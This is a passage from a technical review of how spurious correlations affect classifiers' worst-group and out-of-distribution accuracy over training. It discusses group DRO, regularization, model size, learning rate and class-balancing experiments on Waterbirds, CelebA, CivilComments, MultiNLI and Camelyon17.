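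In an idealized single-neuron network, the weight on the core feature grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ) once the spurious weight has settled, where λ is the minority's share of the data. If the core weight starts at 0.01, it takes about three times as long to overtake the spurious weight with a 1% minority as with a 5% minority. Minority accuracy in this model therefore collapses at the start and may recover late. No example appears twice, so memorization cannot interrupt the recovery, as it could in a deep network that makes many passes through a fixed dataset.

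### A trade-off for unseen domains

A domain that contributed no training data has no minority examples to memorize or to correct the network. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, use a linear model to show how ID and OOD performance can then move in opposite directions. The target is a number *y* that depends on the core features in the same way everywhere. Each spurious feature equals *y* plus noise, and the size of the noise depends on the domain:

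$$y = \gamma^\top x_{\mathrm{core}} + \epsilon, \qquad x_{\mathrm{spu}} = y + \alpha_{\mathrm{domain}}\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{spu}}$$

Refitting a linear regression to the training domain with one more spurious feature always lowers the in-distribution (ID) risk, where risk is the expected squared error. Adding the feature raises the out-of-distribution (OOD) risk if its noise differs enough between the training and test domains.

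For example, suppose there is one core feature with variance 1, and *y* equals that feature plus an error with variance 1. A regression on the core feature alone has a risk of 1 in every domain. If the noise in the spurious feature has a standard deviation of 0.5 in training, the best regression on both features puts a weight of 0.2 on the core feature and 0.8 on the spurious one, and its ID risk is 0.2. In a new domain where the noise has standard deviation α, its risk is 0.04 + 0.64α². At α = 1 this is 0.68, so using the spurious feature still helps, but at α = 3 it is 5.8, far worse than using the core feature alone. The two regressions have equal risk at α ≈ 1.2, so the spurious feature can be somewhat noisier in the new domain than in training and still do no harm.

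Teney and colleagues compare two regressions, each fitted exactly, so their theorem concerns the choice of features and not the length of training. It also assumes linear relations, and a deep network does not come with a list of features to include or leave out. But the example shows how accuracy in a new domain could fall during training if a model first learned the core feature and then gradually moved weight from it to the spurious one. The ID risk would fall throughout, from 1 to 0.2. With α = 3, the OOD risk would fall from 1 to 0.9 when the spurious weight reached 0.1, then rise to 5.8.

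Such a run would be overfitting to the training domain in the strict sense. Teney and colleagues report some inverse patterns on real datasets. The analyses of learning order give little reason to expect this in a network trained from scratch, which learns the simpler or stronger spurious feature first. It is more plausible in a model that already has useful core features when training begins.

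## Experiments that vary model size, regularization and group proportions

If networks do badly on minority groups because they memorize, then shrinking the network, regularizing it more strongly or balancing the groups should help. A smaller or more strongly regularized network can memorize less, and balanced groups make the spurious feature less useful. Researchers have tried all three changes, but they mostly compared models after training. Those comparisons measure the final gap between groups, and only a few results provide evidence about whether accuracy fell during training.

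### Group DRO

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a pretrained language model, on MultiNLI. They compared ERM with group DRO, whose formal objective is

$$\hat{\theta}_{\mathrm{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of training examples in group *g*. Because the objective uses a separate average for each group, the 56 waterbirds on land can determine its value as easily as the 3,498 landbirds on land. The method needs a group label for every training example, but not for test examples.

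The algorithm keeps a weight *q<sub>g</sub>* for each group. At every step it multiplies each weight by e<sup>ηℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the group's current loss and η is a small constant, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the network with each example's gradient multiplied by its group's weight. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 2 and 0.1. If the losses stay the same and η = 0.01, the weights after 100 steps are 0.87 and 0.13. The harder group keeps gaining weight until the network fits it about as well as the other.

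Upweighting is simpler than group DRO because it fixes the weights in advance, usually in inverse proportion to group size. If the loss is a convex function of the parameters, some choice of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO. Deep networks have non-convex losses, and Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex example in which no fixed weights give that solution.

The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, under three training regimes.

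| Regime | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
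| | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

### Training to convergence

The standard runs lasted 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. By the end, ERM had fitted at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. Average test accuracy was 97.3%, 94.8% and 82.5%, but worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%.

Group DRO ended within a point of ERM on CelebA and MultiNLI, since almost no training loss remained for it to reduce.

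Waterbirds is an exception, because group DRO reached 76.9% there, 17 points above ERM. Sagawa and colleagues nonetheless summarize the results as showing no improvement. The test set contains 642 waterbirds on land, so sampling error is only about 2 points. A possible explanation is that many networks have zero training loss, and group DRO leads training to a different one than ERM does by giving the minority extra weight before the loss vanishes.

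### Stronger penalties

An L2 penalty adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss, which discourages large parameters. Weight decay has a similar effect by shrinking the parameters slightly at every step. Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, which was enough to keep the models from fitting the training data perfectly.

Under ERM, these penalties left the network with high training error on the worst group in both Waterbirds and CelebA, and worst-group test accuracy fell on both. Under group DRO, the same penalties raised worst-group test accuracy to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, while average accuracy was still 96.6% and 93.5%. The penalties reduced the generalization gap under both objectives, and the objective determined which group had the remaining training error.

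Even with the penalty, the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO had a training accuracy 15.4 points above its test accuracy in the smallest group and 1.0 point above it in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term *C*/√*n<sub>g</sub>* to each group's loss, where *n<sub>g</sub>* is the group's number of training examples, so that training would fit small groups more closely. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by about one point.

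With BERT, by contrast, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalty strengths between 0.01 and 10 on MultiNLI, and none improved worst-group accuracy. In this setting, group DRO clearly outperformed ERM only with early stopping.

Sagawa and colleagues also searched over penalties and stopping times, choosing by worst-group accuracy on validation data, to compare the objectives at their best. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ERM, 88.0% with upweighting and 91.4% with group DRO. On CelebA, it was 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%, respectively. On MultiNLI, upweighting did slightly worse than ERM (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues think that upweighting's fixed weights overemphasized the rare group and lowered accuracy on the others.

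### Longer plain training helped the worst group

Stopping before the network memorizes the minority raised worst-group accuracy for group DRO but lowered it for ERM on both image datasets. ResNet-50 with group DRO reached 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA after one epoch, well above its accuracy at convergence. With ERM, worst-group accuracy rose from 6.7% after one epoch to 60.0% at convergence on Waterbirds, and from 25.0% to 41.1% on CelebA.

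Average accuracy also rose, from 93.8% to 97.3% on Waterbirds and from 94.6% to 94.8% on CelebA. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank from 87 to 37 percentage points on Waterbirds and from 70 to 54 on CelebA, so minority accuracy did not fall as majority accuracy rose in these runs.

The Waterbirds results resemble those of the two-layer models in which minority accuracy collapses at the start of training and recovers later. Between the first epoch and convergence, worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 93 points and test accuracy by 53, so much of what the network learned from the minority's training images carried over to new ones. On CelebA, training accuracy rose by 86 points and test accuracy by only 16, so memorization could explain more of the training gain. On MultiNLI, training accuracy rose by 21 points between the third and the twentieth epoch, and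 test accuracy did not improve.

Worst-group accuracy could have peaked between the two checkpoints, but the search over stopping times limits how high that peak could have been. The best ERM networks it found were only 4 points better than the converged network on Waterbirds and 7 points better on CelebA. Any fall after a peak in the standard runs was therefore probably small compared with the earlier rise on Waterbirds, and at most moderate on CelebA.

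### Model size with upweighted groups

Having few parameters limits what a network can fit, as a strong penalty does. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues varied the number of parameters while giving each group the same total weight in the loss. On CelebA, they trained ResNet-10 networks, varying the layer width from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they took fixed features from a pretrained ResNet-18, computed between 1 and 10,000 random projections of them, and trained only a linear classifier on these projections.

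Larger models had lower average error but higher worst-group error on both CelebA and Waterbirds. The narrowest CelebA network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group's training images and 25.6% of its test images. Networks wide enough to fit all the training images misclassified more than 60% of the worst group's test images. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 projections, and every model with zero training error had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%.

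Networks trained by ERM without upweighting had high worst-group error at every size, always above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds, even though the largest models had the lowest average errors. As in the linear model, upweighting helped most when the model was too small to memorize the minority, and this benefit disappeared in larger models.

The small upweighted network was also less accurate overall, with an average error of 11.3% on CelebA, compared with 4.6% for the widest ERM network.

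Sagawa and colleagues then varied the regularization penalty and model size together. Strong penalties lowered the worst-group error of large upweighted models but raised their average error, and had little effect on small models. Strong penalties did not always cancel the effect of size. With λ = 0.1, a small network still had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA, while larger models seemed to do better on Waterbirds. ERM still performed poorly at every penalty, as in the 2019 experiments.

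### Group proportions in a simulation

Experimenters cannot change one property at a time in real datasets, because groups also differ in difficulty and label quality. Sagawa and colleagues therefore simulated 3,000 training examples, 90% of them from the majority. The features resemble those of their linear model, but have 100 core coordinates with noise variance 100 and 100 spurious coordinates with noise variance 1.

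The simulation reproduced the results found on images. With upweighted groups, a small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the largest models' worst-group error levelled off at around 55%. The largest models made no training errors and did very well on new majority-group examples.

Two changes to the data reversed the effect of size:

- When Sagawa and colleagues made the groups equal in size, large models had lower worst-group error than any small model.
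- When they replaced the spurious coordinates with noise unrelated to the attribute, a large model again did best.

They also varied the noise in the spurious coordinates while keeping the core coordinates unchanged. Small models outperformed large ones only when the spurious coordinates were at least as informative as the core ones. Making the spurious coordinates more informative hardly affected small models but raised the worst-group error of large ones. Increasing the majority's share hurt models of every size. These results fit the linear explanation, in which large models learn the solution that requires less memorizing.

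The simulation gives good evidence about causes, since only the property under study changed. It is weaker evidence about deep networks, because the model is a linear classifier on random projections and does not learn its own features. Evidence from trained image classifiers is less controlled but consistent with the simulation. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares versions of datasets in which different groups are underrepresented. Classifiers tuned for average accuracy did poorly on minority groups in every version, especially those with two underrepresented groups and a stronger spurious correlation. They relied on the spurious feature almost exclusively when it was simple, such as the brightness of a background.

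### Larger pretrained models

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied how model size affects worst-group error when the groups are unknown and so cannot be upweighted. They trained models by ERM until they fitted nearly all the training data, and averaged each group's error over the last ten epochs. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, with either pretrained or random initial parameters. They used Waterbirds, MultiNLI, the usual CelebA task and a second CelebA task of detecting lipstick, where earrings are the spurious feature.

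Larger models did not have higher worst-group error in any of these series. Among pretrained models, worst-group error fell steadily with size on Waterbirds, where it was about 18% lower for ResNet-152 than for ResNet-18, and on MultiNLI. It hardly changed on the two CelebA tasks. Among models trained from scratch, size made little difference on any dataset.

LaBonte and colleagues repeated some of these experiments with balanced classes, for example equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds. This balancing requires only the class labels and leaves the backgrounds unbalanced. With it, increasing ResNet size helped much more on Waterbirds. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size but did not make larger ResNets better than smaller ones.

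They also fine-tuned newer image networks and BERT models, with 3.4 million to roughly 100 million parameters, without early stopping. With a suitable balancing method, worst-group accuracy rose with size by up to 12 points among models that fitted all their training data and up to 40 points among those that did not. Even the largest BERT model did not fit all of MultiNLI, and worst-group accuracy on that dataset improved greatly with size. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell slightly once the models were large enough to fit all the training data.

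Without balancing, or with an unsuitable balancing method, increasing model size either did not change worst-group accuracy or lowered it, most severely on CivilComments. The suitable method differs between datasets, and some methods made accuracy collapse during long training. Average accuracy increased with model size in every case.

### Why the results on size differ

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they changed size under different conditions.

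| Experiment | Balancing | Starting point | Worst-group accuracy in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, main experiment | Groups upweighted | Random parameters, or fixed pretrained features | Lower |
| Sagawa and colleagues, ERM | None | Same | Poor at every size |
| Pham and colleagues | None | Pretrained | Higher on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, flat on CelebA |
| Pham and colleagues | None | Random parameters | Flat |
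| LaBonte and colleagues | Classes, suitable method | Pretrained | Generally higher |
| LaBonte and colleagues | None, or unsuitable method | Pretrained | Flat or lower |

The training objective explains part of the conflict. Increasing model size lowered worst-group performance where small upweighted models had performed well on that group. Pham and colleagues did not include small upweighted models for comparison, and their results without pretraining agree with the 2020 ERM results, in which worst-group performance stayed flat as model size increased. LaBonte and colleagues describe the harm found in 2020 as a result about ERM with unbalanced classes, but it appeared only in models trained with upweighted groups.

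The results also depend on the range of model sizes tested. The 2020 experiments began with models too small to fit the training data, and the harm appeared as the models became large enough to fit it. Pham and colleagues mostly compared models that could already fit nearly all of the training data, so they could not have seen that change.

Pretraining probably explains most of the improvement with size. In the 2020 Waterbirds experiment, the pretrained features stayed the same and only the number of random projections grew, which added capacity to memorize without adding better information about birds. Replacing a pretrained ResNet-18 with a ResNet-152 adds capacity but also changes the features, which may represent the bird better. Networks trained from scratch did not improve with size, which supports this explanation, but none of these studies varied feature quality separately from the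 number of parameters.

Two tests from 2026 give little reason to expect larger networks to help reliably. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares ResNets with 18 to 101 layers on seven datasets. The larger networks were slightly better overall, but not consistently better for the worst-off group.

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) evaluated 194 models that classify an image by matching it to text descriptions, without training on the benchmarks. Across all models, the rank correlation between parameter count and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars, where the background and a second object are both spurious features. Models with more parameters often differ in other ways, including their training data. Among models that differed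 only in the size of the image network, the larger ones averaged 0.6 points lower in worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars.

The UrbanCars average is weak evidence that larger models do worse, since the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and the smaller in 13. The amount of training data predicted worst-group accuracy more consistently, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.41. These models were never trained on the benchmarks' majority groups, so any preference for spurious features must come from pretraining.

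### Learning rate and weight decay

Comparisons of model size usually use the same learning rate (the step size of each parameter update) for all models or choose it by average accuracy. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that the learning rate can greatly affect accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation. They trained networks by ERM, usually until the networks fitted all the training data. Higher learning rates raised this test accuracy on a range of datasets and architectures, up to the point where training became unstable.

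One of their datasets shows two handwritten digits side by side. The left digit determines the class, and the brighter right digit matches it in 97.5% of the training images. Across learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, accuracy ranged from 85% to 96% for ResNet-18 and from 42% to 96% for the larger ResNet-50. A researcher who tested only one learning rate could therefore attribute a large difference in accuracy to size, even though both networks reached 96% at their best rates. But the learning rate does not explain every such difference. On images that combine a digit with a photograph, ResNet-50's best accuracy was still 13 points below ResNet-18's.

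The effect was smaller on natural photographs. The worst-group accuracy of a pretrained Swin Transformer, another image network, varied between 40.9% and 48.2% on CelebA. These limits are close to the accuracies of converged and tuned ERM in the 2019 experiments, and far below that of group DRO.

Barsbey and colleagues propose that large steps quickly increase the size of the network's outputs while it still classifies by the spurious feature. Suppose 95 majority examples have a margin of 2 and 5 minority examples have a margin of −2. With the logistic loss, the minority accounts for 47% of the total loss. If all the outputs triple, it accounts for 99%, because the loss is large for confident mistakes and near zero for confident correct answers. Barsbey and colleagues prove that the minority's share grows in this way, and argue that the resulting large updates disrupt the parts of the network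 that use the spurious feature. With small steps, the network can keep those parts and memorize the minority examples.

The proof shows that the minority dominates the loss, but only experiments support the claim that the network responds by learning the core feature. Across learning rates, accuracy correlated very strongly with the minority's peak share of the loss during training. On digits coloured to match their class, networks trained at a high learning rate first relied on colour and later shifted to shape. Training past a perfect fit hardly changed test accuracy at high or low learning rates, so these experiments do not show a late decline.

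Other settings can improve accuracy almost as much as the learning rate. On the coloured digits, Barsbey and colleagues got a best ResNet-18 accuracy of 92.2% by varying the learning rate, 91.2% by varying momentum, 90.3% by varying batch size and 89.7% by varying the L2 penalty. A high learning rate combined with an L2 penalty reached 94.3%. The claim that large learning rates are special depends on the combination of accuracy and compressibility, which is how much of the network one can remove without losing accuracy.

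The benefit of an L2 penalty under ERM contrasts with the harm that Sagawa and colleagues found in 2019. Their penalties were strong enough to prevent a perfect fit, and accuracy on the minority then fell under ERM. A milder penalty may only change how the network fits the data. The effect may also depend on what is penalized. *Elastic Representation* (2025) penalizes the network's features instead of its parameters, and on CelebA the accuracy of the minority groups rose steadily as the penalties grew.

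Recent variants of group DRO still depend on such settings. *STaR-DRO* (2026) treats weight decay as part of the method and recommends values of about 0.05 to 0.15. It also recommends starting with ordinary training, since a group's loss can be high at first simply because the network has not yet learned useful features.

A good value at one learning rate can be a bad one at another. *Rank2Replace* (2026) reports the following worst-group accuracies for group DRO.

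| Learning rate | No weight decay | Weight decay of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 53.4% | 58.2% |
| 0.001 | 58.3% | 49.3% |

Raising either setting alone gained about 5 points, but raising both lost 4.

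## Measurements taken over the course of training

Researchers have to test the same network at several checkpoints to find out whether its accuracy on a group or domain fell during training or was low all along. Studies that did this with image and text classifiers found cases where accuracy fell. The clearest falls occurred when training repeated or upweighted the examples of a rare class, probably because the network overfit those few examples. Evidence of overfitting to a training domain comes mainly from images of lymph-node tissue.

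### Falling worst-group accuracy

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, fine-tuned ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and BERT on CivilComments and MultiNLI. They plotted each group's validation accuracy during training, averaged over three runs. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy decreased as training continued. In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues wrote that these experiments had also shown a dramatic decrease on CelebA, and that nobody had explained it.

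These networks trained on batches with the same number of examples from each class. The 2023 experiments also included networks trained without this balancing. The table gives worst-group test accuracy (in percent) at the end of training, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Dataset | Without class balancing | With class balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.4 ± 1.0 | 72.6 ± 3.2 |
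| CelebA | 44.1 ± 0.9 | 66.3 ± 3.2 |
| CivilComments | 63.8 ± 6.2 | 60.2 ± 2.7 |

On CelebA, balancing still gave a 22-point advantage after 20 epochs, despite the fall. On CivilComments, after 10 epochs, any advantage had disappeared.

### The collapse under upsampling and upweighting

In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues traced the fall to the way the classes were balanced. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 Base, an image network with 88 million parameters, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT Base on CivilComments. They compared training without balancing to three methods:

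- Subsampling discards random examples from the larger class before training until both classes have the same size.
- Upsampling keeps all the data but draws from each class equally often.
- Upweighting multiplies the loss on the rarer class by the ratio of the class sizes.

The larger class outnumbers the smaller by 3.31:1 on Waterbirds, 5.71:1 on CelebA and 7.85:1 on CivilComments. Training lasted 100 epochs on Waterbirds and 20 on the other two, with three runs per method and no early stopping. The CelebA runs used about three times as many updates as usual.

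Worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during training under both upsampling and upweighting, until it was no better than without balancing. The collapse on CelebA also occurred with ResNet and Swin Transformer networks. Accuracy did not collapse in this way on Waterbirds, whose classes are closer in size.

Subsampling was the best method on CelebA, with an average worst-group accuracy of 74.1%. But it did harm on Waterbirds, because the larger class, landbirds, contains a small minority group, landbirds on water. Discarding landbirds at random reduces that group from 184 images to about 56.

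### What the network overfits

LaBonte and colleagues believe that the network overfits the minority group within the rarer class, because training repeats or upweights that group's examples so heavily. This is the opposite of overfitting to the majority. If an epoch on CelebA draws as many photographs as the training set contains, 20 epochs with upsampling use each photograph of a blond person about 67 times and each photograph of a non-blond person about 12 times, compared with 20 times for every photograph without balancing.

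Training accuracy can show whether the network memorized the photographs of blond men or misclassified them while fitting the majority. LaBonte and colleagues trained on CelebA until the training loss was roughly 0.001. Blond men make up about 2.9% of the draws under upsampling, and a misclassified example has a loss of at least 0.69. If the balanced runs also reached a training loss of roughly 0.001, the network misclassified at most about 5% of the training photographs of blond men. Nearly all of its test error on blond men must then be a generalization gap.

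But repetition cannot be the whole explanation. Over the same number of updates, the network trains on each blond person equally often under subsampling and upsampling, and in the same group proportions. The methods differ in the other class, where upsampling uses 138,503 different photographs and subsampling only 24,267. The harm may come from memorizing one class while learning the other from much more varied examples.

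The explanation also fits CelebA better than CivilComments. In the 2023 experiments, the worst group on CivilComments was toxic comments that mention an identity. This is the larger of the two toxic groups, with 17,784 training examples, so the network may have overfitted the toxic class as a whole.

A 2024 experiment by LaBonte and colleagues also supports the idea that unequal repetition matters. They discarded only part of the larger class, leaving a ratio such as 2:1 or 3:1, and then upsampled the smaller class. This mixture had the highest worst-group accuracy of all the methods on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%). On CelebA it did not beat subsampling, but the collapse was much milder.

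*Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance* (2023) also found overfitting to the training examples of rare classes, and concluded that well-tuned training can prevent it. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* tested a mechanism involving the majority group instead. Late in training, a network's internal features for all examples of a class can converge on the class average, which mostly reflects the majority group. The paper found no such convergence on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI within the usual number of epochs.

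### Why the benefit of weighting can be temporary

The theory of linear classifiers gives a reason why accuracy would fall back to its unbalanced level. With long training, a linear classifier approaches the max-margin solution, which weighting does not change, so any benefit from upweighting must fade. Subsampling changes the dataset itself, so its benefit can last.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) trained a linear classifier on data with 1,200 noise features. The core feature alone was enough to separate the classes. The spurious feature had a correlation of 0.8 with the label and was four times as large as the core feature, so the classifier learned it faster. When every group had equal weight, worst-group test accuracy was good at first but declined with further training. Subsampling the majority groups also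 gave good accuracy, and Idrissi and colleagues recommend it partly because it stays stable in long training runs.

In an invented example of how the decline can start, 80 majority examples each have a weight of 1 and 20 minority examples each have a weight of 4. At first, the two groups' gradients on the spurious feature's weight are equal and opposite, so they cancel. But the larger example weights make the classifier memorize the minority sooner. By the time minority examples have margins of 5 and majority examples have margins of 3, the minority's total gradient has shrunk to about 0.5 and the majority's only to about 3.8, so training now increases the weight on the spurious feature.

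In this account, the network first overfits the minority, which lets it rely more on a feature that works for the majority. It is unknown whether this happens in the deep networks, and LaBonte and colleagues leave the theoretical explanation to future work.

### Methods that depend on early mistakes

Just Train Twice, a popular method for datasets without group labels, relies on worst-group accuracy starting low and rising. It trains a network briefly, collects the training examples the network misclassifies, and trains a second network that sees those examples more often. This works if the early mistakes come mostly from the minority. If worst-group accuracy is high at first and falls later, the early mistakes include fewer minority examples than later ones would. LaBonte and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the method may be justified only with appropriate class balancing.

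LaBonte and colleagues tested this assumption in their 2023 experiments. They selected the held-out examples with the highest loss, using either an early checkpoint or the final network. The table shows what percentage of these examples belonged to the worst group or groups.

| Dataset | All held-out data | Highest loss, early checkpoint | Highest loss, final network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50 | 45 | 45 |
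| CelebA | 1 | 7 | 25 |
| CivilComments | 7 | 37 | 51 |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 20 | 4 |

On CelebA and CivilComments, the worst group made up a larger share of the final network's largest errors than of the early network's, as expected if accuracy on that group had fallen. The reverse was true on MultiNLI, where the classes are equal in size from the start. This evidence is indirect, because the number of selected examples could differ between the columns. Blond men were still seven times as common among the early mistakes on CelebA as they were overall, so falling accuracy makes the method less effective but not useless.

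### An unseen hospital

The most detailed measurements for domains come from Teney and colleagues, who used the Camelyon17 dataset. They started with ten DenseNet-121 image networks that the dataset's creators had trained on Camelyon17 from different random seeds. In each network they replaced the last layer, which turns the features into a prediction, and kept the other layers fixed. They trained the new layer by ERM for 1 to 10 epochs, with ten seeds for each length, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

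Within each of the ten networks, the number of epochs mattered, but the seed of the last layer made little difference. In nearly all of them, higher ID accuracy went with lower accuracy at the unseen hospital. However, the ID accuracies covered only a narrow range, and in some networks the pattern is visible only in enlarged plots.

To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues trained further sets of 24 last layers together, with an added penalty:

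$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

Here *h* is the feature vector of image *x*, and the gradient of classifier *g<sub>i</sub>* measures how its output responds to each feature. The penalty is large when two classifiers respond to the same features, so it pushes them to use different ones. Among these classifiers, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy, peaked and then declined. Teney and colleagues interpret the peak as the point after which a model overfits to the ID data.

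In the ordinary classifiers, OOD accuracy falls with more epochs, but the earlier rise is barely visible. The rise and the peak are clearest in the classifiers trained with the penalty, which differ in the features they use as well as in training time.

The features were fixed, so they cannot have got worse. The new layer must have shifted weight toward features that work better at the training hospitals than at the new one. This setup is close to the linear model that Teney and colleagues analyze, but less like ordinary training, in which the features also change.

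### Five more datasets

Teney and colleagues also recorded ID and OOD performance after every epoch on five other datasets, without the diversity penalty. They used ERM and four common alternatives, including class balancing and methods that blend training examples, with ten seeds each. They found inverse patterns on four of the five datasets, but the strength of these patterns varied greatly.

| Dataset and task | Shift | Result |
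|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv: assign abstracts to 172 categories | Later time period | Clear trade-off between epochs and between methods |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | Inverse pattern, with fine-tuning and with fixed features |
| CivilComments | Worst group | Marked trade-off with fine-tuning, minimal with fixed features |
| WildTime-Yearbook: classify portraits as male or female | Later time period | Mostly positive relation, small trade-off at the highest accuracies |
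| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission: predict a patient's return to hospital | Later time period | Mostly positive relation |

When Teney and colleagues fine-tuned networks on CivilComments, ID and worst-group performance usually peaked at different epochs and then declined. This agrees with the decline that LaBonte and colleagues saw on the same dataset with a much larger version of BERT. When Teney and colleagues trained only the last layer, the trade-off almost disappeared, so changes to the features seem to matter on this dataset.

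The Waterbirds result can be reconciled with the 2019 experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, in which ERM had far lower worst-group accuracy when stopped after one epoch than at convergence. A run can improve greatly after the first epoch and still lose some accuracy after a later peak. Teney and colleagues also asked a different question, which was whether the epoch with the highest ID accuracy was the best for the worst group.

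### How the selection of models can hide a decline

Large comparisons of finished models had rarely, if ever, reported that OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. Teney and colleagues argue that the way researchers chose the models can explain this, and demonstrated it with their own Camelyon17 data. They kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for exactly 10 epochs and plotted all ten pretrained networks together. The inverse pattern disappeared, leaving a vertical line of nearly equal ID accuracies and widely varying OOD accuracies, as Wenzel and colleagues had found in a large 2022 comparison.

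A plot of the final checkpoints of different networks, all trained for the same number of epochs, can hide a fall in OOD accuracy during training. Fixing the number of epochs removes the variation in training time that produced the pattern, and combining the networks adds large differences in OOD accuracy unrelated to training time. Suppose OOD accuracy falls from 90% to 86% in one network and from 75% to 71% in another, while ID accuracy rises from 97.0% to 97.4% in both. The plot shows only 86% and 71% at the same ID accuracy, so neither fall is visible.

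Choosing models by ID accuracy has a similar effect. Teney and colleagues criticize a benchmark whose creators tuned every method for ID performance, obtained 98–99% ID accuracy each time, and then reported no correlation between ID and OOD performance. ID accuracy varied too little for them to have had much chance of finding one. Testing many architectures does not solve the problem, because different architectures often learn similar solutions.

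The criticism shows that earlier comparisons could have missed declines, but it does not establish how often declines occur, which Teney and colleagues say is hard to estimate. The clearest pattern they found also depends on classifiers trained to be unusual, which an engineer using standard methods would be unlikely to get.

### Different best stopping times

Even when accuracy hardly declines, the best time to stop training can differ between test sets. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, trained ResNet-18 from scratch for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They tested it on the CIFAR-10 test set and three related ones, CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and CINIC-10. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs, in percent, and the best epoch in one run.

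| Test set | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 50 | Epoch 100 | Best epoch in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81 | 82 | 83 | 83 | 170 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 68 | 70 | 70 | 71 | 120 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 66 | 67 | 68 | 69 | 84 |
| CINIC-10 | 56 | 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 |

Şimşek and colleagues conclude that the best epoch for the ID test set may not be the best for other data. The best epoch came earlier on test sets with lower accuracy, as one would expect if long training favored CIFAR-10 itself. But average accuracy did not fall on any test set through epoch 100. On CINIC-10 it was the same at epochs 10, 50 and 100 to the nearest point, so a small fluctuation could determine which epoch had the highest accuracy. They describe the memorization after epoch 10 as benign because accuracy still rose slightly on both ID and OOD data.

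From about epoch 5, the average loss on the test sets increased while accuracy was still improving. The network was becoming more confident in its wrong answers, which raises the loss without adding errors. A researcher who tracked only the loss would have missed the improvement in accuracy and reported a decline.

A poor choice of checkpoint can reduce accuracy much more for rare groups. Idrissi and colleagues tested seven training methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, using validation data to choose both the settings and the epoch. Selecting by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group test accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, with a drop of 15.6 points for ERM. These figures combine the effects of stopping time and settings such as the learning rate.

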